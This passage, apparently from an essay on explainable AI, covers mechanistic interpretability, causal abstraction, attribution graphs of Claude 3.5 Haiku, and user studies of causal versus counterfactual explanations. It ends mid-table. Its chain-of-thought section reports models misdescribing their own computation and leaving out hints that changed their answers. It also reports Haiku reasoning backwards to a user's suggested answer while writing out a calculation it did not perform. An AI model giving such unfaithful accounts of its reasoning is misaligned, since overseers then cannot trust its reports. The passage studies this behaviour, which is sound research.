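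*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to recover the steps a trained network takes from input to output. Karimi calls it a successful case of exact causal discovery, because researchers can observe and change every part of the network's computation. But he adds that nobody can follow billions of small operations, so researchers also need a shorter description that is still true of the network.

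### Copying an activation from one run to another

An *activation* is the number that a neuron, or some other component of a network, produces for a given input. *Activation patching* tests what that number does:

1. Run the model on a base input and record the output.
2. Run it on a different input, the source, and record the activation of the component being tested.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the component's activation with the one from step 2. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
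4. Compare the new output with the output from step 1.

If f is the model, x the base input, x′ the source input and h(x′) the recorded activation, the effect of replacing h with h(x′) is f(x, h ← h(x′)) − f(x). This replacement is an intervention, like changing an input, except that the variable is inside the model.

Suppose we have one of the two adding programs but don't know which. We can see that it stores one intermediate number, and we can overwrite it. The base input is (1, 2, 3), with a total of 6, and the source input is (10, 20, 40), with a total of 70.

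| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate number, base input | 3 | 5 |
| Intermediate number, source input | 30 | 60 |
| Base run with the source's number copied in | 30 + 3 = 33 | 1 + 60 = 61 |
| Effect through the intermediate number | 27 | 55 |
| Effect by other routes | 37 | 9 |

If the patched run returns 33, we have program A, and if it returns 61, we have program B. The last two rows show a *causal mediation analysis*, which divides the difference of 64 between the two totals into the effect through the intermediate number and the effect by other routes. We measure the effect by other routes by switching to the source input while holding the intermediate number at its old value. The two effects add up to 64 because these programs only add, but they may not add up to the total difference in a network whose components interact.

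Researchers use such measurements to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs and is thought to produce the behaviour in question. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that nobody can test every possible circuit in a large network, so existing methods decide on each component individually. This can fail for the same reason that the but-for test fails for the applicant with two grounds for rejection. If two components carry the same information, patching either one alone may change nothing, making both look irrelevant.

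Patching can also combine activations that never occur together. In a dispute about this described by Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention may activate "dormant pathways", leading researchers to find a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation can still predict and control the network's behaviour. That is a good reason to use the explanation, but it doesn't show that the network used this mechanism to produce the original output.

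### Matching a network to a simpler algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a standard for deciding whether a simple algorithm describes a complicated network. The algorithm describes the network if we can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's, and if corresponding interventions on both give corresponding results. Geiger and colleagues developed the standard for neural networks, building on a definition that Beckers and Halpern published in 2019.

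*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-item task from Geiger. The network must determine whether two comparisons have the same result. One is whether the first item equals the second, and the other is whether the third equals the fourth. A natural hypothesis is that the network makes each comparison separately and then compares the results.

With words instead of lists of numbers, the base input might be "cat, cat, dog, fox". The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the source input, the first pair is "cat, dog", which doesn't match. If we copy that result into the algorithm's base run, neither pair counts as matching, so the answer becomes "yes". The hypothesis passes this test if the network's answer also becomes "yes" when we patch the activations that supposedly hold the result of the first comparison.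 *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The result of the comparison may be spread across several neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore train an *alignment map*, which converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. Researchers swap some of these numbers between runs, then convert the full set back into activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

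### Attribution graphs: from Dallas to Austin

Causal abstraction requires someone to propose an algorithm first. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method for finding the steps without a proposed algorithm. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the *language model* Claude 3.5 Haiku. A language model is a network that continues a text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time.

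Neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated concepts, so Ameisen and colleagues train a more readable substitute for most of them. The substitute for Haiku's neurons has 30 million units. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. (The researchers call these units "features", but they are inside the model, unlike the input features of a loan application.) An *attribution graph* for a given text shows the active units and how much each contributes to later ones. A contribution is the sending unit's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the receiving unit. The researchers remove the least influential units and group the rest by hand.

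In one example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might first work out the state and then its capital. The graph shows a two-step path from Dallas to Texas and then, together with "capital", to Austin. It also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested the graph's account by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas units, the Texas units became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the units for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They then suppressed the Texas units and activated the California units found with a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is a form of patching, and its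 result is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step representing the state.

In another example, the input was a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, followed by a question about which other symptom to check for. Haiku's output was visual disturbances. The input never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but units representing it were active. Suppressing them changed the output to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor could not have learned from the input and output alone that the model had represented preeclampsia.

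Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model sometimes plans rhymes. Units for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the line that would end with one of them. When the researchers inserted a different planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. But they found units for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

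They report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, where "satisfying" is their own judgement. The published examples are successes, so they show that such steps exist in this model but not how common the steps are. Some interventions also had to be unnaturally strong. For example, they had to set the synonym units to six times their normal activation to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym. This shows that the units can change the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the units do at normal activation.

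Ameisen and colleagues evaluated the method more systematically on a smaller model with 18 layers. After they excluded easy cases, the substitute predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original for half of the test texts. The influence of one unit on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first unit off. However, when they made the same change in both models, the results diverged more with each layer.

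The graphs also leave out several kinds of cause:

- They don't explain *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on. Asked to choose the year in which World War II ended, Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph traced this to the "B" next to 1945 but didn't show how the model picked out 1945.
- Some of the original model's activity has no counterpart in the substitute. The graph represents it as "error nodes", which influence later steps but have no explanation themselves. For a request with scrambled spelling, almost everything on the scrambled words was error.
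- They show only active units. Haiku has units that lead it to decline a question and that are active by default, so it answers only if something suppresses them. To explain a made-up answer, one would need to know why these units were inactive.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making such graphs of other models, so outside researchers can look for similar gaps.

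### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a complete search may leave more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute the rule for the staircase lamp, which is on when exactly one of two switches is up. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit.

The rule that a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up can be broken into steps in different ways. One algorithm checks whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, then turns the lamp on if only the first check is true. Another checks whether only the first switch is up and whether only the second is, then turns the lamp on if either check is true. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such algorithms of limited depth.

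Eighty-five circuits computed the rule perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed. Two of the 56 algorithms were also tested by matched interventions. Both passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

Larger hidden layers made the problem worse. As the layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four rules.

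Some of these explanations may be compatible, because a network can contain two circuits that are each enough to produce the output. Running a circuit in isolation also shows only that it could produce the behaviour, not that the whole network relies on it. But this can't explain the result for algorithms, because matched interventions on the whole network didn't distinguish between them.

Méloux and colleagues consider two responses. If an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, it may not matter that others do so equally well. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If uniqueness does matter, researchers could use stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving components out. Preferring the smallest circuit wouldn't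 single out one explanation in these experiments.

It is unclear how far this problem applies to large models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in language models from three families, using ordinary questions. It tried every subset of each group to see which were sufficient for the answer. More than one subset was often sufficient when the model was unsure of its answer, but this was less common when it was confident. So the problem also occurs outside toy networks, though it may be milder when a model has a clear answer.

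As with the bank's rule, the researchers know the true causal model, including every equation in the lamp network, but they can't say which summary of those equations is *the* explanation.

### Maps that do the work themselves

A very flexible alignment map can make an algorithm fit a network that doesn't implement it. Suppose program A keeps three numbers in memory: u = x + y, z, and a spare copy of x. It returns u + z. For the base input (1, 2, 3), these numbers are 3, 3 and 1. We can define a new number v = u + z − x, which equals y + z, the intermediate step of program B.

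If we copy v = 60 from the source run and leave z and x unchanged, the map has to set u to 60 − 3 + 1 = 58 to translate this back into program A's memory, and program A returns 58 + 3 = 61. Program B would return the same value, and the two programs also agree for every other pair of inputs. Program A therefore passes as program B, even though the map, rather than program A, adds y and z. A map restricted to rotations could not have done this here, so whether program A passes depends on which maps we allow.

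Sutter and colleagues prove, much more generally, that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under certain assumptions. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has a state that produces it. The map can then recover the input from the layer, calculate whatever the algorithm requires, and return a state that leads to the required answer.

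They also tested this on language models with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". With flexible maps, an algorithm for this task reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so there was no learned procedure to discover.

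One reply is that the proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data and apply it to new cases. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this, but their maps did work on unseen test cases, at least those similar in kind to the training cases.

A better reply is to allow only linear maps. With these, accuracy came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and it rose as the model learned the task, as it should in a meaningful test. However, a linear map would miss anything the network encodes non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable this way, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. This is mildly reassuring, but researchers who search mostly with linear maps are unlikely to find exceptions.

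Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the untrained copy equally well, the match is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, which is known as *chain of thought*. The model may or may not have followed the steps it wrote, even though they lead from the question to the answer in ordinary language and so look like the causal explanation people want.

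Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When asked how it had calculated this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph instead showed one path estimating that the sum was near 92 and another computing its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The two combined to give 95. As with programs A and B, the method Haiku described gives the right total for any two numbers, but the description isn't faithful to the steps Haiku took.

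Without looking inside a model, researchers can test whether its written reasoning omits a cause of its answer. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, since it is the only thing they changed, although a model may also change its answer by chance. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

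Turpin, Michael and colleagues used a similar design in an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks, and the models' explanations systematically omitted the cues.

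Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They gave the models six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer models.

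The percentages also depend on what counts as a mention. A model's output might include a user's suggested answer without stating that the model relied on it. *Measuring faithfulness depends on how you measure*, a 2026 paper cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), examines how much such results depend on the classifier that makes this judgement. The choice of text to examine matters too. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a divergence in faithfulness between a model's thinking text and its final answer. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

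A model that leaves a hint out of its written reasoning may still have used the steps it did write. Because the model reads its own text as it continues, researchers can test a step by altering it and letting the model continue. If the answer changes, the step mattered. If the answer stays the same, the step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have reached the same answer another way.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how a hint affected Haiku's reasoning. They gave it a problem that required multiplying 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and told it that the user had got 4 as the final answer. The written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the units for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved its response away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers,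 the written reasoning consistently arrived at those instead.

For an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model calculating the root, and the model's answer stayed correct whatever the user suggested. So a model's written reasoning can be faithful for one problem and not for another. Even for the cosine problem, the graph was incomplete, because it didn't show why the model attended to the user's hint.

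## What an explainee needs to reconstruct a model's reasoning

Someone could print out every step that Haiku took in the cosine problem, and most people who read the printout would still have no idea what the model would do with a different hint. The record would be faithful, but nobody would have reconstructed anything. Reconstruction is something the explainee does, so to find out whether an explanation has achieved it, we have to test the explainee. They should be able to:

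- predict the system's output for inputs they haven't seen,
- say what change to an input would change the output, and
- find the faulty step when the system gets something wrong.

In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues hold that a successful explanation lets the user predict what the system will do, including its mistakes.

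These abilities can come apart. The bank's model rejects anyone who earns less than 30,000 or has missed more than two payments. Suppose a rejected applicant hears only "Your income was under 30,000" and concludes that the model looks at nothing else. We ask her to predict the decisions on 100 other people:

| Applicants | Number | Model's decision | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income only | 20 | reject | reject |
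| Low income and too many missed payments | 5 | reject | reject |
| Too many missed payments only | 15 | reject | accept |
| Neither | 60 | accept | accept |

She is right about 85 of them. But someone who knew nothing about the model and always guessed "accept" would be right about 60, so the explanation has gained her 25 correct predictions. We then ask her what would happen if the 25 people with low incomes each earned 30,000. She says the model would accept them all, which is wrong for the five who had also missed payments. She predicted those five rejections correctly but doesn't know what would reverse them.

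Finding a faulty step can take more than either of these. Someone who knows only that program A from the previous section adds three numbers can predict its output when the numbers are small, but can't work out why it gets some sums of larger numbers wrong.

### Being satisfied, and trusting the system

None of these tests measures whether the explainee likes the explanation. Byrne (2023), in *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviews evidence on the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. According to Mueller and colleagues, the gaps in their understanding show when they have to explain it themselves. Someone who has only read an explanation and found it clear may not have noticed any gaps, so an explanation can score high on a satisfaction questionnaire even if it taught its readers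 very little.

Trust is also separate from understanding a model's reasoning. A doctor who has reconstructed how the pneumonia model treats asthma will rightly trust it less. People can also come to trust a system without learning how it works. Mueller and colleagues give the example of telling users that the best physicians in the country contributed to a system. This might persuade a hospital to adopt it, but it wouldn't help anyone predict where the system will fail.

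Holzinger and colleagues' concept of causability partly mixes these things, since their definition requires the expert to gain causal understanding "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a particular context of use. This wording follows standard definitions of usability and makes causability a property of an explanation as used by a particular person, not of the model. In 2020 Holzinger, Carrington and Müller turned the idea into a questionnaire, the System Causability Scale. Experts rate ten statements from 1 to 5, such as that the explanations helped them understand causality or that they didn't need support to understand the explanations.

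This method is quick to use and at least involves the right people. But it records whether experts *believe* they have understood, and the illusion of explanatory depth makes that belief unreliable. It also doesn't record which causes they believe they have understood. A doctor could agree that an explanation helped her understand causality because she now knows what drives the model's risk estimate, or because she thinks she has learned something about the disease.

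### Showing the steps or rebuilding the argument

Developers of expert systems had to decide what to show users long before neural networks made that harder. MYCIN, from the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics by applying rules that people had written. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) describes it as one of the first systems to explain its actions. Users could ask "why" to learn why the program had requested a piece of information, and "how" to learn how it had reached a conclusion. The program answered from a *trace*, a record of the rules it had applied.

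One of MYCIN's rules was, roughly, that if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. A doctor who sees this rule in the trace can tell what the program would have done if the patient had lived elsewhere. The trace is hard to improve on as an account of what caused the output.

However, Mueller and colleagues point out that nothing in MYCIN represented how living in the valley leads to an infection. People there breathe in spores from a fungus in the soil. A doctor who knows this can see that the rule will miss a patient from Chicago who has just spent two weeks in the valley, but someone who has only the trace can't. So a trace can show that a program applied the wrong rule, but a doctor needs outside knowledge to see that a rule is wrong about patients.

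The trace also left out the strategy behind the rules. The fungus rule required the program to establish that there was an infection before considering its type. This diagnostic method was implicit in the order of the conditions, but MYCIN couldn't state or justify it. Later researchers built some systems that could explain their strategy and others that recorded the medical knowledge the rules were based on.

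Moore and Swartout, two critics of the early systems, used the term "recap as explanation" myth for the belief that a summary of the program's steps is enough to explain its reasoning. Physicians wanted something better. When asked to rank 15 abilities that a diagnostic system should have, they put explaining its decisions first and never making a wrong diagnosis fourteenth. But doctors may have had other reasons for not adopting MYCIN. Mueller and colleagues also report that a consultation took 20 minutes, someone had to type in all the patient's data, and the wards had no computer terminals.

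Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, proposed a different method. Wick and Thompson argue that a good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information that the program didn't use. Their tool, REX, therefore treated explaining as a second problem, to be solved after the first. (Here it is the tool that "reconstructs", and what it rebuilds is an argument for the conclusion. The explainee may or may not be able to reconstruct the program's inferential process from it.)

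In the concrete dam example described earlier, the program inferred the erosion from the damaged pipes, while REX's story began with the erosion and moved on to the pipes, then the drainage, and finally the high pressure.

Wick defends this partly by comparison with people. Human experts can't remember many of the details of how they solved a problem, so when asked, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as what textbooks say. He suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. But it also makes them hard to rely on as evidence of what the expert did. Haiku's textbook account of how it added 36 and 59 has the same weakness.

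### Is a rebuilt argument still causal?

Wick distinguishes *world explanations*, which are about things such as how the heart works, from *decision explanations*, which are about the steps by which a system solved a problem. REX's account of the dam is plainly a causal world explanation. Whether it also causally explains the program's decision depends on what it implies about the program.

Suppose the program has a single rule, "if the pipes are damaged, conclude erosion", and never uses the drainage rate. An engineer who has read REX's story might expect the program to reach a different conclusion if someone entered "drainage normal", but its answer would stay the same. She has learned some hydrology from the story, but not which inputs would change the program's answer.

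An explanation can still leave out some of the program's steps, rename them or merge a thousand of them into one. Causal abstraction allows this, provided that interventions on the explanation and on the program give matching results. "Your income and your missed payments are each checked against a limit" is a fair account of the bank's model even if the software does the checks in 40 lines of code. REX, by contrast, added links that the program didn't have and reversed an existing one.

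Wick also suggests that if a system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explainer could substitute a simpler one. That may be fine for someone who only wants to know whether to repair the dam, but it would hide a bad strategy as easily as a complicated one. The arthropod classifier that responds only to webs could come with a convincing explanation that the animal is a spider because it has eight legs and no wings. The user would discover that the classifier relies on webs only when it labelled an empty web "spider".

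Rebuilding an argument can expose errors. Wick notes that a system may contain rules learned from experience, and that trying to justify such a rule may reveal exceptions. If someone tried to build a textbook argument for the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, they would fail, and the failure would be a warning. Success is much less informative, because a program can reach a reasonable conclusion for a bad reason.

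Developers have less choice in how to explain trained models than Wick and Thompson had with their system, because trained models have no readable trace to start from. Mueller and colleagues expected developers of newer systems to struggle to produce even the kind of explanation that users found inadequate in the early 1980s.

### Few causes, chosen for the person who asks

Knowing how people explain things to one another helps in making a model's reasoning understandable to them. Miller draws four findings from the social sciences. People ask why one thing happened *instead of another*, expect one or two causes rather than all of them, and find causes more helpful than probabilities. Explaining is also a social exchange, in which the explainer bases the explanation on what they think the other person already believes.

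The alternative that someone has in mind, which Miller calls the *foil*, determines which causes are worth mentioning. Eight legs explain why the arthropod program answered "spider" instead of "beetle", but they don't explain why it didn't answer "scorpion", since scorpions also have eight. The program's computation is the same in both cases, and an explanation that picks out the legs is true in both, but it helps only someone who was wondering about beetles.

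Miller argues that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless it comes with a cause that explains it. Mueller and colleagues describe an example from Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2015). One explanation of why someone gave money to a museum is that people who visit its portrait gallery are more likely to donate. Another is that looking at faces makes people more generous. People consider the second kind better because it gives a mechanism.

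This preference could make explanations of a trained model misleading. If a model predicts donations using gallery visits as an input, then "it predicted a donation because she visited the portrait gallery" states a real cause of the prediction. The remark about faces is about visitors, and the model may contain nothing that corresponds to it. An explainer who followed people's preference would add that remark, doing what REX did with the dam.

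Mueller and colleagues list more habits of this sort. People want disproportionately more evidence before they accept a complex explanation than a simple one, but they don't mind several causes if the causes form a simple chain. They will also call an explanation good when it has gaps or flaws. Most of the research behind these claims studied schoolchildren or gave college students simplified problems, so it is uncertain how well it applies to professionals who use a complicated system every day.

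### What people do with the gaps

Giving someone only one or two causes is risky if they assume there are no others. Byrne reviews evidence on *causal discounting*, in which people who know of one cause of an event give less weight to other possible causes. The applicant who heard only about her income did something similar when she concluded that payments didn't matter.

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, build a theory on this problem. They hold that when an explanation leaves out part of the causal story, the explainee may fill the gap with a guess. Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, so the car drove at 50, hit a bump that its sensors couldn't detect, left the road and crashed. They sort the causes into three kinds:

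- how the software represented the situation (a limit of 50 km/h),
- what caused it to represent the situation that way (the sign, the camera and the debris), and
- what contributed to the crash without affecting the representation (the bump).

Interventions show why the kinds are worth separating. Cleaning the camera would have made the software represent the limit correctly. Repairing the road would have prevented the crash, but the car would still have misread the sign and driven at 50. If the owner hears only about the bump, everything she hears is true, but she may guess that the car was keeping to the speed limit and is therefore safe on any smooth road.

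Research cited by Jacovi and colleagues suggests that people fill gaps in an explanation by imagining what a person would have done. This research goes back to a 1944 experiment in which people attributed human behaviour to simple moving shapes. Ehsan and colleagues (2021) found that even computer science students attributed human-like thinking to AI systems. Highlighted words, a common format for explaining a language classifier, are especially easy to misread in this way. A person might highlight a sentence because it is important, because it is unclear or because they disagree with it, so a reader can easily give the highlighting a meaning that the method doesn't support.

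Jacovi and colleagues compared many current explanation methods with their scheme and concluded that each leaves out at least one part of it. The comparison was qualitative and didn't test users, so it shows where people would have to guess but not how often they guess wrong. To fill these gaps, they propose giving a "complete" causal narrative and letting people explore what would have happened in other cases.

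The demand for completeness conflicts with Miller less than it seems to, because "complete" here means that each *kind* of cause is represented, whereas Miller says that people rarely expect an explanation to include every cause. The complete story of the car has about half a dozen facts in a simple chain. It leaves out how the network recognises digits and why the manufacturer put the camera where debris could cover it.

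Some of the tension remains, because someone still has to decide what to leave out. A reasonable rule is that an explainer can omit a cause if the explainee already knows about it, or if it will be the same in every case they meet. The bank doesn't have to mention that its computer was switched on. It could even omit the rule about missed payments when talking to an applicant who will never miss one, but neither the bank nor the applicant knows whether that will be true.

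Explaining is a social exchange, so the explainer can start with one cause and add others when the explainee's questions show they are needed. No single answer has to be complete. In 1988, Moore and Swartout wanted expert systems to explain in this way, which included interpreting a follow-up question in light of what the system had already told the user. MYCIN could already answer some questions of the form "Why didn't you conclude Y?" But the method depends on the explainee noticing that something is missing, and a person who has filled a gap with a plausible guess has no reason to ask about it.

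Jacovi and colleagues count on experience to correct such guesses. For them, an explanation succeeds if it gives the explainee a *coherent* mental model, one that further observations of the system don't contradict. If an observation does contradict it, the explainee revises it. Jacovi and colleagues don't require the explanation to be correct, since completely faithful explanations that people can read are probably unattainable.

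Coherence is close to the test of predicting new outputs and has the same weakness: it depends on which cases people happen to see. The owner who thinks her car respects speed limits has a coherent mental model until the next time the camera is dirty. Jacovi and colleagues accept that someone has to decide how much searching for contradictions is enough. Where a rare error could kill someone, it seems better to look for the error in the system than to wait for a case that contradicts the explainee's mental model.

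### Do causal explanations help people predict?

Researchers have tested few of these ideas on users of AI systems. Keane and colleagues (2021) reviewed almost 120 papers on counterfactual explanations in explainable AI and found that fewer than 20 percent included user tests.

In an early experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, more than 200 participants saw examples of how a system behaved, along with automatically generated explanations, and then took a test of how well they understood the system. Explanations of why the system had done something led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had *not* done something led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately.

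Here, a plain causal explanation improved both understanding and trust. The "why not" result doesn't fit easily with a simple reading of Miller, since those explanations address an alternative directly. One possible reason is that explaining why something didn't happen answers a question only for people who expected it to happen. If the system chose which alternative to explain, and the participant had a different one in mind, or none, the explanation didn't address a contrast the participant was considering.

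Later studies compared "because" explanations with counterfactual explanations. The theory behind them is that people who hear "she was under the limit because she drank little" at first picture only what happened, whereas people who hear "she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more" picture both what happened and the alternative. The counterfactual should therefore give people more information to reason with, but also require more mental effort.

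*Features of Explainability* (2022) distinguishes categorical features, such as whether someone has an empty stomach, from continuous ones, such as their weight. Warren and colleagues reported in 2023 that counterfactual explanations satisfied people more than causal ones and led them to trust the system more, but both kinds helped them equally to predict its decisions. Warren and colleagues saw this as an ethical problem, because developers who choose the explanations users prefer could increase trust without increasing understanding.

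In the experiments in Celar's thesis, *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, which Byrne supervised, participants saw 16 decisions by an imaginary app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses the person's weight and gender, how much they drank, how long they took to drink it and whether they had eaten. Each decision came with a one-sentence explanation, which was causal for some participants and counterfactual for others. Other groups saw the same cases disguised as judgements about whether a chemical is safe to handle, with unfamiliar technical terms in place of weight and drinks. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases without explanations.

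A group of 177 participants also rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but the wording again made no difference to how many predictions they got right. It didn't affect their confidence either. They did better on alcohol than on chemicals, correctly predicting 66 percent of the decisions about alcohol and 56 percent of those about chemicals, when guessing would give 50 percent. On 16 cases, that is about two and a half more correct predictions than guessing for alcohol and one more for chemicals.

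These are poor results for reconstruction, and the explanations themselves may be part of the reason. "Because she drank few units" and "if she had drunk more units" both tell people which way a feature pushes the decision, but neither version gives a threshold. By Woodward's standard they explain little, because people can use them to answer hardly any what-if questions. The cases were also hard, since the researchers had picked people whose blood alcohol was just above or just below the limit. People would have needed something like a formula to settle every case, because knowing the direction of a feature's effect wasn't enough.

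The experiment also had no group that saw the 16 decisions without explanations, so it doesn't measure how much stating a cause helps, only how two ways of phrasing the same cause compare. The 66 percent may be due more to the examples, and to what people already knew about drinking, than to either kind of explanation.

The wording did matter when people had to decide for themselves. Another 173 participants imagined that the new cases described them, and said whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactual explanations agreed with the app more often, though the difference was not large. They also rated the explanations only slightly higher this time, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

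The advantage also wasn't consistent. People did better with counterfactual explanations on eight of the 16 cases and with causal ones on six. Counterfactual explanations helped more when the correct answer was "under the limit" or "safe", and causal ones helped more when it was "over the limit" or "unsafe". This may be because an explanation works best when it mentions the bad outcome, as in "he would have been over the limit if he hadn't eaten" for a safe case and "he was over the limit because he hadn't eaten" for a dangerous one. If so, people benefited from a vivid warning rather than from the difference between causes and counterfactuals.

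### When the system is wrong

Two further experiments, with 184 and 186 participants, reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations. It now judged, for example, that someone was under the limit because they had drunk on an empty stomach. Such an app is unrealistic, but it is a clean test of whether people reconstruct the system they are shown or the one they expect.

When the app was wrong, participants using the alcohol app seem to have relied largely on their own expectations. They found its explanations less helpful than participants using the chemical app found theirs, and their judgements matched the app's decisions less often. This reverses the pattern for the correct app, where familiarity had helped. According to Celar, counterfactual explanations also no longer had an advantage for people's own decisions when the app was wrong.

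"Accuracy" in these experiments means agreement with the app, so a low score can be a good sign. Someone who refuses to drive after ten drinks, whatever the app says, has made the right decision. But "over the limit" is a wrong prediction if the app says otherwise, and the mistake comes from the habit Jacovi and colleagues describe of filling in a system's reasoning with one's own. An inspector who has to find out where a system fails needs to avoid this habit.

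The chemical app is more worrying because its decisions were just as wrong, but participants had no knowledge that could conflict with them. They rated its false explanations as more helpful than other participants rated the equally false ones about alcohol. An explanation can help people find a faulty step only if they know enough to recognise one, so the people who most need it, because they don't know the subject, are the least able to check it.

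### Learning about the model, believing it about the world

Even an accurate explanation of a model can leave people with false beliefs about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions about the world?* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments on this, with 364 participants in total. After reading counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions, people became more likely to think that the features it used were causes in the real world, though nothing they had read justified this.

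The mistake is understandable. A listener told that "the program would have rated her healthier if she had weighed less" can easily miss the words about the program and hear "she would have been healthier if she had weighed less," which in ordinary conversation is a claim about her body. Warren and colleagues' result makes this more troubling, because the form of explanation that people like best can also mislead them in this way.

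In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn found that explanations had less effect on people's beliefs about the world when they came with a warning that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal. Developers could easily add this warning to any explanation. It would stop some people from concluding that asthma protects them from pneumonia, although it wouldn't explain how asthma actually affects their risk.

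## Why training data do not settle what causes what

Tešić and Hahn warned their participants that AI systems capture correlations that need not be causal. This applies to accurate models as much as to poor ones. Training fits a model to records of which values occurred together. Different causal processes can produce exactly the same records, so a model can fit them perfectly without showing which process produced them.

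### One set of records, three causal models

Imagine that a company records whether each employee took a walk (X = 1) and was in a good mood (Y = 1) on a given day. Half of the entries for each are "yes", and the two agree 80 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 entries, 400 show a walk and a good mood, 400 show neither, and 100 show each of the mixed combinations. At least three SCMs would produce these figures:

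- *Walking improves mood.* X is 1 with probability 0.5. Y equals X with probability 0.8 and is the opposite otherwise.
- *A good mood leads to walks.* Y is 1 with probability 0.5. X equals Y with probability 0.8 and is the opposite otherwise.
- *Sunshine causes both.* Nobody recorded the weather, Z, which is sunny (Z = 1) with probability 0.5. X equals Z, because people walk whenever it is sunny and never otherwise. Y equals Z with probability 0.8 and is the opposite otherwise.

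In all three, P(X = 1, Y = 1) is 0.4 and P(X = 1) is 0.5, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.8. They differ only in what happens when someone intervenes, for instance by making everyone walk or by cheering everyone up:

| | Walking improves mood | Good mood leads to walks | Sunshine causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
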